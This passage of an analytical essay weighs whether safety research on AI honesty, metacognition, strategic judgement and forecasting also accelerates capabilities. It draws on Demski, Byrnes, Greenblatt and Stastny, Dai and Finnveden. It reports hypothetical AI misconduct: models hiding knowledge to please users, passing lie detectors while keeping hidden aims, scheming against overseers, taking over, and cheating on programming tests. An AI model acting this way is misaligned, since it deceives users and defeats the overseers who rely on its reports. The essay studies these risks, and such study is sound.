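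A difference between models doesn't show what happens when one model is trained to be more honest. Ren and colleagues tried two simple ways to make two small models from Meta's Llama 2 family more honest. Adding an instruction to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards those that an honest prompt produces raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. The results suggest that modest effort can improve honesty, but honesty scores don't measure whether a model's other abilities changed too. Other researchers have since used the test, including in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which studies steering models towards honesty by changing their internal activity.

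Hendrycks and Woodside thought honesty research might still raise capabilities, because a lie detector could uncover knowledge that a model has but does not use in its answers. Suppose a model gives users the right answer to 60 of 100 questions but internally represents the right answer to 75. On the other 15, it tells users what they would like to hear. If training makes the model report what it represents, its score rises to 75, and it becomes a better research assistant without having learned anything new about the subject.

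MASK could miss this gain. It measures accuracy by the answers a model gives under neutral questioning, and if those were already right, they would stay the same while the answers users see improved. It is unclear how much knowledge models hide. If they mostly lie under pressure, honesty training would do little for a researcher who asks plain technical questions. If they also withhold the truth when asked neutral questions, MASK would record the wrong answer as the model's belief.

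Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that researchers might avoid the problem by studying a model's concept of truth instead of querying its knowledge. A detector based on that concept would flag statements that conflicted with what the model represented as true, without supplying the right answer. But a user with four possible answers could have the model output each one as its answer and keep the one that wasn't flagged. The safeguard would then depend on who had the detector and how they used it.

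Reliability gains are even harder to separate from capability gains when a model learns to assess itself, as the DeepSeek system and the study of self-verification showed. The case for separation is therefore much stronger for correcting a finished model than for training a model to find its own errors.

### Forecasting and commercial appeal

People often describe prediction as the essence of intelligence, and Hendrycks and Woodside list this as an objection to their work on forecasting. They also put prediction first in their own list of general capabilities. To estimate the chance of a war, a system has to find relevant reports, judge how far to trust them and combine them into a probability. A company could use the same skills to estimate whether a new training method will work.

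They reply that forecasting ability and IQ are not strongly related in people, and that even clever people find it hard to become exceptional forecasters. They also expect much of the work to be engineering around existing models, which would leave those models unchanged. The engineering argument is better, because a system that finds the right diplomatic reports for a minister can be built without making any model more intelligent. They give no figures for the claim about IQ, and a weak relationship in people would not show that a machine could learn forecasting without improving at other things.

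If this proves wrong, they would then discourage the work. But they don't specify how much improvement in general capability should count as drift, or who should decide. A published method also stays available after safety researchers stop working on it. The rule would work better if researchers tested for drift before publication, which is one purpose of the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika devised for authors.

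Safety research could also speed up AI without changing any model's abilities, because companies are more likely to release a system that people consider safe. Hendrycks and Woodside accept this but think the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same objection would rule out public discussion of catastrophic risk, which also draws attention to AI and might attract investment. Few safety researchers would want to keep the danger secret for that reason.

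This is a good reply to anyone who demands no effect at all, but it doesn't establish that the effect is small. Trust affects how much work a company gives its AI systems, as well as how many it sells. Better calibration could reduce the supervision that OpenAI's research system still needs. That would speed up research even if every answer stayed the same, so an accuracy test would not detect it.

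Some safety researchers regard commercial appeal as an advantage. Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI argued in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) for safety techniques so effective that they give companies a competitive edge. He reasoned that developers in several countries now build leading systems, that people are only as safe as the least safe model, and that a technique nobody wants to use won't protect anyone. Hendrycks and Woodside accept part of this argument, noting that developers are less likely to adopt a method that reduces capability, but they disagree with Gleave about how much commercial benefit safety researchers should seek.

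### What the rule leaves out

This view mainly excludes work to make AI better at reasoning, finding the truth or reflecting on hard questions so that it can help with long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this proposal and rejected it because they weren't convinced that it would reliably make AI safer, and they saw plenty of neglected safety problems that didn't require it. Many people were already working on general capabilities, so safety researchers could leave those advances to others and use the results.

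CAIS still follows a similar policy. According to its *AI Safety Research*, which lists work from as late as June 2026, CAIS does not pursue research that makes AI safer "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities." This is somewhat looser than the 2022 advice to avoid side effects, since it would allow an honesty method that also made a model slightly more useful.

Waiting for others makes sense if they will develop the necessary skills before the danger arrives. This seems likely for mathematics and programming, where companies can check answers and profit from better ones. It is less certain for conceptual reasoning, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years. Companies might build systems that greatly speed up AI research but are still poor at judging whether a safety plan would work. Under the rule, safety researchers could do little to correct this themselves.

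The rule also excludes general systems for working out what people would believe or value after careful reflection. Hendrycks and Woodside expected such systems to have extremely large effects on capabilities, so they preferred the narrower work on moral philosophy. People who hope to hand safety research over to AI need it to notice mistaken assumptions in any part of a plan, whether about ethics, mathematics or the behaviour of another AI system. A model that is honest and well calibrated, but no more accurate, could warn them that its safety proof has only a 30% chance of being right, but it might not be able to find the faulty step or write a better proof.

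## The view that unreliable AI help is the larger danger

Abram Demski accepts that improving AI's reasoning would speed up AI progress, but thinks safety researchers should consider working on it anyway. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he assumes that AI companies will race ahead and rely on AI for their safety research whatever outsiders do. If their systems are better at sounding right than at being right, the companies may follow bad advice and cause a disaster. The idea builds on an argument by another safety researcher, John Wentworth, and Demski calls it conjectural.

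Wentworth was criticising research on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that may be scheming. He thinks catastrophe would mostly come from later, much stronger systems, so the important question about early systems is whether they help people make the later ones safe. He expects the typical path to catastrophe to involve slop, not scheming.

### How a company could act on a safety plan that doesn't work

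In Wentworth's story, a company builds an AI system that greatly speeds up research. Its safety team asks the system how to align a superintelligence, and the system returns a plan that looks good. The plan is wrong, but the team can't safely test it, because an unsafe superintelligence could kill everyone. The team also can't rely on experience, since it has only worked on weaker systems. The team concludes that it has solved the problem. The company then uses its AI to build a stronger one, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

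Suppose the plan is to question each new model about its aims and retrain it until a detector finds no sign of lying. This might work on every model the company has, but a much more capable model might learn to pass the detector's test while keeping its aims, and no experiment on the weaker models would reveal that.

This can happen even if the early system has no bad goals. But Demski adds that the final system may well be a schemer, because the company trained it with safety measures that didn't work, so someone who mainly fears scheming can also worry about slop.

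An example with invented numbers shows how much slop could matter. Suppose an AI writes 100 safety plans, 10 of which would work, and a team approves 9 of those 10. If the AI argues persuasively for every plan, the team might also approve 54 of the 90 bad ones, so only 9 of its 63 approved plans would work. If the AI instead reports most of the faults, the team might approve only 9 bad plans, and half of its approved plans would work, even though the number of good plans is the same.

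### The four properties Demski wants

Demski doesn't think larger versions of current models will be enough. He wants researchers to find out why models fail in this way and to design systems that don't. He calls the goal "coherence" and illustrates it with four properties.

A system's values should hold across contexts. Models can already reason fairly well about ethics when asked an ethical question. But a system that helps build its successor will spend much of its time programming, and its values need to affect the code it writes. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, show how easily good behaviour can disappear when the context changes. Demski notes that preventing them wouldn't necessarily make a system's values hold across contexts.

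An AI system should also apply its beliefs wherever they are relevant. Otherwise, it might correctly explain that AI systems can behave differently during tests, and then design a safety test that doesn't account for this.

A system should reason its way to a conclusion rather than rationalise one, and give up a conclusion it can reach only by an invalid step. The models that gave Demski false proofs instead assumed the result they were meant to prove. This puzzled him, because models have learned from a great deal of sound mathematics. He would have expected them to write mostly valid steps, with a few slips, and then fail to reach the result. He can think of several explanations but doesn't know which is correct.

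Finally, a system should be able to detect the limits of its knowledge. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces, and these probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about what to say. An even split between "1912" and "1913" probably means the model lacks the date, but an even split between "In" and "The" may reflect only uncertainty about how to begin the sentence. Demski thinks models invent facts because nothing in their design naturally separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

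Much of this falls outside the limits that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. They would accept some work on knowing one's limits, which is close to calibration, but a model that updated its related beliefs whenever one belief changed would be better at almost every task, including AI research. One commenter saw the properties as basic skills of good researchers, and expected AI systems to pass tests for them within a year or two if someone built the tests and enough money was at stake. Companies might then not need safety researchers to develop these skills.

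### Logical induction

Demski thinks that logical induction gives a plausible sketch of a reasoner with good habits of this kind. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) sets out the theory. Standard probability theory is little help with unproved mathematical claims, because it requires whatever follows from one's assumptions to be at least as probable as the assumptions. A theorem must therefore have probability 1 from the start, even if the proof takes a century to find, and no real reasoner can meet that standard.

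Garrabrant and co-authors replace it with a standard based on betting. In their model, a market trades shares in mathematical sentences, and each share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 60 cents represents a 60% belief that the sentence is true. The market sets new prices every day, while a slow but reliable process proves more and more sentences. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Each must be efficiently computable, meaning the time it takes to compute its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

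A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to the sentences that is logically consistent with the proofs so far. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

For example, let A be the sentence that a certain equation has a solution, and suppose the market prices A at 60 cents and "not A" at 55 cents. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.15. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1 and gain 15 cents either way. If the market made the same mistake every day, the trader would gain 15 cents a day forever at no risk. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so in the long run its prices for A and "not A" must add up to $1.

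A logical inductor also has to learn from patterns. Suppose a program's output is always even, but proving this for each new input takes a month. If the market kept pricing the sentence for each new input at 70 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, take a 30-cent profit and then buy the next. Its profits would grow without limit, though it would never risk more than 70 cents. The market therefore has to raise the price of these sentences towards $1 before the proofs arrive. Where no efficient program can find a pattern, the price reflects the overall frequency. The very distant digits of π seem to have no such pattern, so the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle near 10 cents.

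Garrabrant and co-authors proved that logical inductors exist by giving a procedure that computes one. Roughly, it combines all the traders' strategies and looks for prices at which the traders together can't make much money. The procedure is far too slow to use, and its guarantees concern the long run, so they don't establish how good the prices will be by any particular day.

Demski is attracted to the theory because it guarantees something about the process of reasoning, which nobody can do for current reasoning models. A practical version might discourage slop, because in such a market a trader that backs convenient conclusions loses money to one that notices the invalid steps, and so has less and less effect on prices. But Demski offers no design for an AI system that works this way.

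### Whether to share such ideas

The examples show why some people Demski knows thought AI developers taking inspiration from logical induction would do net harm. A model that removed contradictions from its beliefs and noticed patterns before anyone could prove them would be better at any kind of research. The theory has been public since 2016, so they would now want to keep quiet about any way to make it work in practice.

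Demski answers with a story about an imagined technique he calls belief propagation, which makes a model apply its knowledge in almost every relevant context. In one version, the inventor keeps it secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later, a future model, GPT-7, argues with superhuman skill for inadequate safety measures, which become standard. If the inventor publishes then, hardly anyone notices, and humanity soon dies out. In the other version, the inventor publishes at once and companies adopt the technique. AI advances faster, but GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments prevail over bad ones far more often. Demski admits that the story assumes an unrealistically amazing insight.

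One commenter would still have kept the idea secret because they considered belief propagation too central to AI capability, and preferred to hope that GPT-7 would not yet be much good at AI research. They advised showing such ideas to a few trusted people and approaching the companies later, perhaps when competition left only a few months to work on alignment. Demski thought this plan was doomed because outsiders would find it even harder to do anything significant by then. The commenter replied that a large enough efficiency gain, demonstrated on a small model, might still persuade a company to listen.

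### Whether less slop just means more capable AI

Steven Byrnes thinks an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well. In the comments on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, he asks why an AI whose safety ideas only sound good would have better ideas about self-improvement. If its ideas for improving itself don't work either, its developer can't use them to build a dangerous successor. He thinks Demski's reasoning, taken to its conclusion, implies that people should build extraordinarily powerful AI right away so that it can solve alignment. He has also pointed out that safety researchers could get an equally helpful assistant by waiting six months.

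Demski replies that companies can test short-term results much more easily than long-term ones. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes to its own training. Eighty make it worse, and the company discards them after a day of tests. Twenty raise its scores, but two of those also introduce a fault that will appear only several generations later. The company makes rapid progress even though most of the ideas were bad, but it keeps both faults. The AI can also learn from short-term results during training, so it may become good at predicting those while its judgement of long-term effects remains poor.

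AI can become convincing faster than it becomes accurate. Demski watched a developer try a tool meant to build a whole application from one prompt. After a few simple examples, the developer called it magic, but the excitement faded over the next few hours. Demski concluded that the tool worked well mainly on the examples developers were likely to try first. He expects later systems to impress people for weeks or months before the faults show, without really improving on unfamiliar problems.

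Byrnes has another argument, which would hold even if slop and weakness were different things. He thinks the main ability AI still needs in order to become dangerous is forming correct, coherent understandings of any complex subject, and that removing slop would more or less provide it. A defender of Demski's view had imagined bringing helpful abilities forward by three days while bringing dangerous ones forward by one, but Byrnes expects one day for one day. He also sees no benefit in having this understanding early, because superintelligence would follow about as soon after it whether it arrived tomorrow or in 20 years, unless something else is holding AI back now that won't be later. The obvious candidate is computing power, but he thinks the world already has far more than superintelligence would need.

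Demski agrees that better understanding would make AI capable of more things sooner, but he is concerned that current systems do very well on a large set of tasks and then fail suddenly on slightly different ones. People test a system on the tasks that are easy to test and assume it is just as good at the rest, and the system may make the same mistake about itself. If its performance declined gradually as the tasks changed, people would have more warning.

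He therefore thinks that comparing safety progress with capabilities progress leaves out an important factor, how many mistakes people make along the way. He imagines a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs, and magic shoes that would make the teenager both faster and wiser. He considers it a tough call, but would hand over the shoes if he cared more about the teenager's chance of reaching adulthood than about the expected length of the teenage years. Another commenter objected that people who want to race ahead can already find plenty of reasons for confidence, so taking away one of them wouldn't make up for the lost time.

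Byrnes similarly expects someone to build superintelligence whether an early AI fails to solve alignment by producing slop, by admitting that it doesn't know or by deceiving people. In his view, the AI researcher Yann LeCun already wrongly believes he has solved the problem, with no help from AI. Demski accepts that his position partly depends on what companies would do with good advice. In the example of the 100 plans, a company that goes ahead only with an approved plan builds unsafe AI 54 times with the persuasive system and 9 times with the candid one. A company that goes ahead regardless has a working plan in 9 cases out of 100 with either system. If the leading companies would go ahead regardless, Demski says, sharing almost any insight relevant to capabilities with them is a bad idea.

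Demski also concedes that work against slop will almost surely advance capabilities in general, that it does harm if slop turns out not to be the main danger, and that it must not make scheming much more likely. Byrnes concedes that some tools help safety research without bringing danger much closer, such as a bot that explains jargon on the forum LessWrong. He also says that safe superintelligence is harder to design than superintelligence that need not be safe, partly because trial and error works for the latter. This is close to Demski's point about testing, so they largely agree on why safety falls behind. They disagree about whether anyone can improve AI's judgement of safety plans without removing the main obstacle to superintelligence, and neither offers a relevant experiment.

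### Whether AI systems still write false proofs

Demski's main evidence that models tend to give convincing answers rather than correct ones was his own experience with models from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose flawed proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the errors in proofs by OpenAI's o1. A colleague predicted that a later model would write proofs so subtly flawed that only a team of mathematicians could find the errors. Demski replied that he could ask the model for a version that a computer could check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't provide one.

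By 2026, Demski's complaint was partly out of date. He had described AI's attempts at his own problems as "worse than useless", but the best entry in the second round of First Proof got most of its research-style problems essentially right. However, the graders also had to read a lot of worthless text, and Daniel Litt's complaint about buried mistakes is essentially the same as Demski's. The best systems now produce far more correct proofs, but a reader still can't trust a proof just because it looks right.

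Demski's own research is on "tiling agents", a theory of when one agent can justifiably trust another, which might eventually show when people can trust an AI. He told a commenter that models could help with this research if they were less likely to make up proofs.

However, one would expect AI's arguments to become as reliable as they are convincing in mathematics first, because a computer can check the proofs. A checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system. For example, a theorem might show that an AI will never resist being switched off, provided that it can't influence the people who control the switch. Better proofs would not help a safety team find out whether that condition holds. Progress in mathematics therefore weakens Demski's example more than it weakens Wentworth's story.

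### Demski's later proposals

In *Dream, Truth, & Good* (February 2025), Demski attributes some of the slop to training that mixes three aims. Training on internet text produces a "dream machine", which can generate plausible text of every kind. Developers then try to make it a "truth machine", which doesn't make things up, and use much of the same training to make it a "good machine", which is helpful, honest and harmless. Someone reading its answer can't easily tell whether a sentence is there because it is likely to be true or because people tend to like such sentences. When a reader suggested that honesty belongs to the truth machine, Demski replied in the comments that the good machine should be honest too, within limits set by helpfulness and harmlessness.

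*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* (January 2026) contains more specific ideas. Demski wants developers to label training texts with facts such as author, date and type, and to train models to answer questions in both directions. A model should be able to date an article and also write an article for a given date, and its answers should fit together by Bayes' law:

P(date | article) = P(article | date) × P(date) / P(article)

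Suppose that an article can date only from 1995 or 2015, and that the two dates are equally common. If a model is twice as likely to write a certain article when asked for one from 1995 as when asked for one from 2015, it should give that article a two-thirds chance of dating from 1995. If it gives 90% instead, its answers conflict, and training would penalise the difference. Demski's brother saw a failure of this kind when he gave Claude some of his emails as a sample of his style. Claude summarised them as clear, concise and professional, which left out what was distinctive about them, and then used the summary to write emails that sounded like Spock from *Star Trek*.

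Other checks are similar. Asking for someone's father's father should give the same answer as asking for their paternal grandfather, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. Demski also wants models to keep the natural variety of their answers. If a model can't produce a real source and invents one, asking ten times should give several different titles, which would warn the user. Current training can make a model repeat the same invented title every time, which makes it look real.

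Demski thinks this approach is less risky than reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, and he hopes to show that other methods offer easy gains in capability. This answers Byrnes better than Demski's original post did, because moving companies to a safer method could reduce the danger even if it didn't delay AI. But companies could also combine his methods with reinforcement learning and get the benefits of both. He hasn't tested the ideas himself, and he acknowledges that training a model to report on its own statistics could make it more aware of its situation.

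### Teaching models to check their own thinking

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that an argument needs another check. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review that compares people with language models, stresses that AI advisers must communicate their uncertainty well for people to know when to rely on them. Seth Herd, a safety researcher who previously studied how the brain makes decisions, is more interested in how a system could use its uncertainty to catch errors before it answers. He makes the case for this in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a post from early 2026, and expects the same skills to improve AI capabilities as well.

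Herd thinks people have many such skills but rarely notice them because they have become automatic. People check their progress on a complex question, recall which conclusions were only provisional, and look for the best case against the answer they favour. Text contains plenty of reasoning but much less about how the writer managed that reasoning, so a model trained on text has less chance to learn these habits.

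Herd's main evidence is a 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. People spent much more of their time thinking about how to approach the problem. The models could do this too but often didn't when it would have helped, and they sometimes repeated checks. Prompting them to use the right kind of thinking improved results in some cases and worsened them almost as often. In another study he cites, models trained to reason at length were often worse than other models at declining unanswerable questions. Some expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a confident answer.

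Herd infers that developers could get large gains from modest work, since the models already have signals of error that they don't fully use. But these studies mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and he suspects newer ones are somewhat better.

He expects better metacognition to help safety in two ways. A model could read hundreds of alignment papers and report fairly where the two sides answer each other and where they talk past each other. He thinks it might help a fair amount if everyone who asked whether it is safe to build very powerful AI got the same careful answer, that nobody knows. A model could also catch itself before acting against its values, for instance when it is about to cheat on a programming test. He warns that this works only if the model's values are mostly good, because better metacognition would make a badly aligned system more consistent in pursuing its own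 aims.

Herd says he isn't advocating the work, though he thinks improving metacognition faster than other abilities would probably do more good than harm. He expects better metacognition to make AI more useful to businesses and to bring self-improving AI closer. He was unsure whether to publish, but did so because developers were already working on metacognition and he thought his post would speed them up only slightly. He acknowledges that even a small speedup could be disastrous.

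A commenter on Herd's post raised a doubt that also applies to Demski's plans. Developers train models partly on whether people like their answers, and people often like slop. The commenter thought that better metacognition alone might lead to much less slop in programming but only slightly less in conversation. Herd agreed that the incentive to please people would remain, but he thinks many metacognitive skills are general and that buyers will care more about correct answers as AI takes over more work. If the commenter is right, the improvement would mainly benefit work that computers can check, which includes much of AI R&D, and the safety team in Wentworth's story would still receive a convincing plan that doesn't work.

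## The view that some kinds of judgement should be brought forward

Companies have strong reasons to make AI better at work they can check quickly, and weaker reasons to make it better at judging a long-term safety plan. Some safety researchers therefore want to develop such judgement deliberately, so that it arrives before more dangerous abilities do. They accept that this would probably speed up AI somewhat, but they want to lengthen the time between the arrival of AI that can do most safety research and the arrival of AI that can cause a catastrophe.

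Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose this mainly for a rushed handoff, in which a company can hold back for a few months at most and people can no longer do most of the safety work themselves. They say such a handoff would pose huge risks and that more time would be far better. They also assume that someone has separately made sure the AI systems aren't scheming. Under these conditions, they want to hand the work over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires.

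### Which skills to advance

An AI system might program better than any person and still be unfit to run safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that it would fall short at conceptual work, at anticipating safety problems, and at strategic decisions where feedback is poor or absent. They also want it to be calibrated across many subjects, to change its mind by the right amount in response to new evidence, and to avoid reasoning towards a conclusion it already favours.

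Greenblatt and Stastny set the standard at roughly the level of the best human safety researchers. They think AI with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers would probably be good enough, even though those researchers disagree strongly about what to do. Bad choices within that range might make the work five times slower, but Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that the risk would rise much if the AI had a moderate amount of time. A large AI workforce could also pursue several of the rival strategies at once.

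The main benefit of the proposal is that targeted training might produce enough conceptual skill in a weaker, less dangerous model, so that a company could stop there. If companies rely on ordinary progress instead, they might not get enough of that skill until a model is far better than people at most other things. Such a model would probably also be better at reasoning in ways that people can't read, which makes hidden bad aims more likely.

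This argument and williawa's warning that better conceptual reasoning would bring schemers sooner could both be right, because they make different comparisons. williawa compares a model that has weak conceptual reasoning with an otherwise similar model that reasons better. Greenblatt and Stastny compare two models that are equally good at conceptual work, one of which is weaker at everything else. An improvement could make any given model more likely to scheme and still reduce the overall danger, if it allowed the company to use a much weaker model.

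An earlier handoff would also give AI systems longer to deal with threats from outside the company, such as a reckless competitor. The systems could spend some of that time improving their own judgement and that of their successors. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI with a good enough start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, but they say nobody really knows how good the start has to be.

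Greenblatt and Stastny don't want to advance every ability that would make AI a better safety researcher. After a handoff, thousands of copies of a system would have to work together for months with almost no human help. They advise against developing this ability in advance because it would speed up AI R&D without helping safety any more than it helps capabilities. They are also reluctant to make AI more useful in general, though they might accept doing so late in an AI-driven acceleration if nothing else would remove the obstacle.

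Greenblatt and Stastny want some kinds of judgement brought forward, and they expect companies to neglect these because short-term commercial incentives do little to reward them. Still, most customers want help with some work that is fairly hard to check, and companies may find methods for this work that also apply to safety research. Greenblatt and Stastny have no firm view on how likely this is.

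Their methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could train models on problems that need similar skills but have answers someone can score, such as forecasting or games in which the player is unsure how the world works. They could also pay experts for large amounts of feedback, and look for kinds of training that unexpectedly improve conceptual work. To test an AI, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest checking whether it reproduces or improves on findings that safety organisations have never published, since it couldn't have read them.

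In philosophy, nobody can get a highly accurate answer just by spending more effort on the question, so a model trained on expert feedback may learn the experts' mistakes too. The proposal could also fail if a handoff requires AI that learns from limited data as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a system could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime and might quickly become vastly superhuman, so there would be no weaker model to hand over to. Greenblatt and Stastny think a handoff probably doesn't require such efficient learning, but they aren't confident.

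### When earlier help is worth the lost time

Suppose that, without this research, AI becomes useful for safety work in month 36 and dangerous in month 42. Safety researchers then have 36 months of work without AI help and 6 months with it. If the research brings both dates forward by three months, they lose three unaided months and gain nothing. If it brings the first date forward by six months and the second by only two, they lose six unaided months and gain four aided ones.

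| Case | Help arrives | Danger arrives | Unaided months | Aided months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | Month 36 | Month 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Both three months earlier | Month 33 | Month 39 | 33 | 6 |
| Help six months earlier, danger two | Month 30 | Month 40 | 30 | 10 |

Let w be the value of an aided month, measured in unaided months. The last case is better than no research if

30 + 10w > 36 + 6w

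which means that w must be more than 1.5. In general, bringing help forward by h months and danger by a smaller number of months, d, is worthwhile if

w > h / (h − d)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of h to d. One of Demski's defenders imagined an exchange of three days of help for one day of danger, which therefore has the same threshold of 1.5. Byrnes expected h and d to move together, in which case no value of w is high enough.

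Greenblatt and Stastny think that AI as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. If that made a month of work with AI help worth 30 months without it, getting the help six months sooner would be worthwhile even if the danger also arrived 5.7 months sooner. Someone who expects this much from AI will therefore accept a lot of acceleration to gain a little more time with AI help before the danger arrives.

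The model's most serious omission is whether researchers can trust the AI's help. Suppose that an aided month is worth five unaided months if the AI's advice is sound, but sets the work back by five months if the advice is convincing and wrong. With a 60% chance that the advice is sound, the expected value of w is 1. Researchers would then get the equivalent of 40 months in the last case, fewer than the 42 they would get with no research. The exchange is worthwhile only if the chance of sound advice exceeds 65%.

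Better judgement could also make each aided month more valuable. If the research raised w from 1 to 1.3, the last case would be worth 43 months, slightly more than the original 42, even though w was still below 1.5. But a treaty that needs a fixed amount of calendar time would have 40 months instead of 42, however good the help was. In the model, a month's value also doesn't depend on how close it is to the arrival of dangerous AI, although the last months before then may be the most valuable because researchers can study systems that resemble dangerous AI.

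### What the company would have to do

The case for a handoff depends on there being more conceptual work than people could do in time. Suppose a company's rival is three months from AI that improves itself rapidly, and that dealing with this safely would take people 25 to 125 years of thought. AI would have to do the work 100 to 500 times as fast. Some supporters think it could, if each copy thought 50 times as fast as a person and having many more workers sped up the work by another factor of ten or so. But if people had to follow and approve everything, the gain might be only about ten times, even with good tools for checking. The company would therefore have to let the AI systems work mostly unchecked.

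Better conceptual skill reduces the danger only if the company changes its plans because of it. A careful company would stop at a smaller model that could now do the job, and spend the saved time on testing. A company that trained until a fixed date would end up with an equally large model that was better at working out how to deceive its overseers. If humans had to check all of the AI's work, the speed of checking would limit the output, so the extra skill would add risk without adding much safety work.

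Strategic skill could also help a company's leaders or a government seize power illegitimately. Safeguards against a scheming AI wouldn't stop them, since they could change the safeguards. An early handoff to a system that turned out to be scheming would be worse than a late one, because it would rule out other ways for things to go well, such as a rival's failure or drastic action by governments.

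### AI that advises people to stop

Better judgement might help without any handoff, if it persuaded people to pause AI development. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety and philosophy, suggests this in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. A strategically competent AI might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, is too dangerous because the AI itself isn't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. It might then convince people to pause, or help them do it.

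Dai's proposal is for people who are fairly confident that AI of about human ability will be aligned but worry about the rest of the transition. They might doubt that anyone can align superintelligence, or that people will solve the philosophical problems it raises in time. Dai warns that the effort could backfire if the earlier systems are misaligned, because they could use better strategy to take over. One commenter on Dai's post thought that strategic competence would also bring forward the risk from only moderately misaligned AI.

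An AI system may not need much competence to advise slowing down. It could notice that the people who know most about alignment disagree dramatically about whether anyone is on track to solve it, and conclude that slowing down is wise for anyone who doesn't want to take a big risk. Herd had a similar hope for AI with better metacognition. But if such simple reasoning is enough, further research on strategic skill may add little, and the harder problem is getting people to act on the advice.

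Carlsmith's example of two rival countries shows why good advice might not be enough. Each country has reason to wait only if it believes the other will wait too. An AI built by one country could recommend a pause for excellent reasons, and the other might still suspect a trick. Both would need a way to check that the AI's judgement was sound and that nobody had trained it to favour one side. Some people who sympathise with Dai think such checks will take deliberate work on auditing and institutions, whereas strategic skill will mostly improve as models do.

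The company that builds the AI may not welcome its advice either. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that an honest system that understands its situation well might tell staff that their company has been very reckless. The company would then have a reason to train this out of the system, or not to give it good judgement in the first place. The company's leaders might also understand the risk and accept it. They might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no takeover risk, because any realistic agreement to coordinate would probably leave them with less power.

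Another comment on Dai's post suggests that companies might succeed in punishing AI systems during training until they are "very biased against accurate assessments of risk" from greater capabilities. Research on reliability would then have to both teach good judgement and protect it from developers who preferred a different answer.

### AI for understanding the world

Lukas Finnveden makes a broader case in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes, because very few powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. His estimate of the risk would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that danger.

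Finnveden suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good to make AI better at understanding and predicting the world relative to its ability to build new technology. He counts forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as understanding, and programming, robotics and AI R&D as building. People who build things can usually test them, describe them with fairly exact mathematics and divide the work into specialised parts. People who try to understand the world more often have to combine messy information from many fields and correct for political bias. The two may therefore benefit from different methods, though Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to each of these contrasts.

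AI research is hard to classify under this view. Choosing which experiments to run depends on weighing incomplete evidence, so better understanding would help a company choose them even if it didn't help with the programming.

Finnveden warns that much of this work may not last. Methods based on human knowledge tend to lose to methods that make better use of more computing power, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Companies will also spend far more than safety researchers can on anything that makes AI generally useful. He therefore prefers projects that can use a lot of computing power but that companies have less reason to pursue.

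In one such project, AI systems would write questions about tomorrow's news, other systems would forecast the answers, and others would read the next day's papers and score the forecasts. This could produce vast numbers of practice questions with little human effort. For long-range forecasts, researchers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about what happened later. They could use such a model to learn which kinds of argument tend to predict events decades ahead. Dating the text is difficult because a website may have updated an old article in a way that reveals later events.

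Finnveden also proposes a test in which one team tries to make AI give forecasts that are as subtly misleading as possible, while other people use its advice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, a scheming AI could probably mislead people too, especially about the distant future. He recommends not pursuing research on how to train models usefully on AI-written text. Forecasting experiments that exclude the past century would need it, but it would be very useful for capabilities, and he expects capabilities researchers to explore it anyway.

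### Tools and changes to the model

Some of these projects would not change the model itself. A forecasting service could use an existing model to search the news, make several estimates and combine them. A minister would still decide how to act on the result. Some people who share Dai's goal prefer to build tools that help groups of people think strategically, because this may involve less of a trade-off than making AI itself a better strategist. A misaligned model could still give bad advice through such a tool, but it would not have gained any new skills to use in its own plans.

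Training a model on millions of forecasts is different, because the model may then use what it has learned in everything it does. Everyone who uses the model gets the improvement, including people who work on capabilities. A model with bad aims can use the improvement too.

Tools can also be used to change models. Finnveden's question generator could begin as a test of forecasting ability, and a company could then train models on the questions. He values good tests partly because they inspire people to work for years to beat them, which is an advantage only if the skill being tested is safe to improve.

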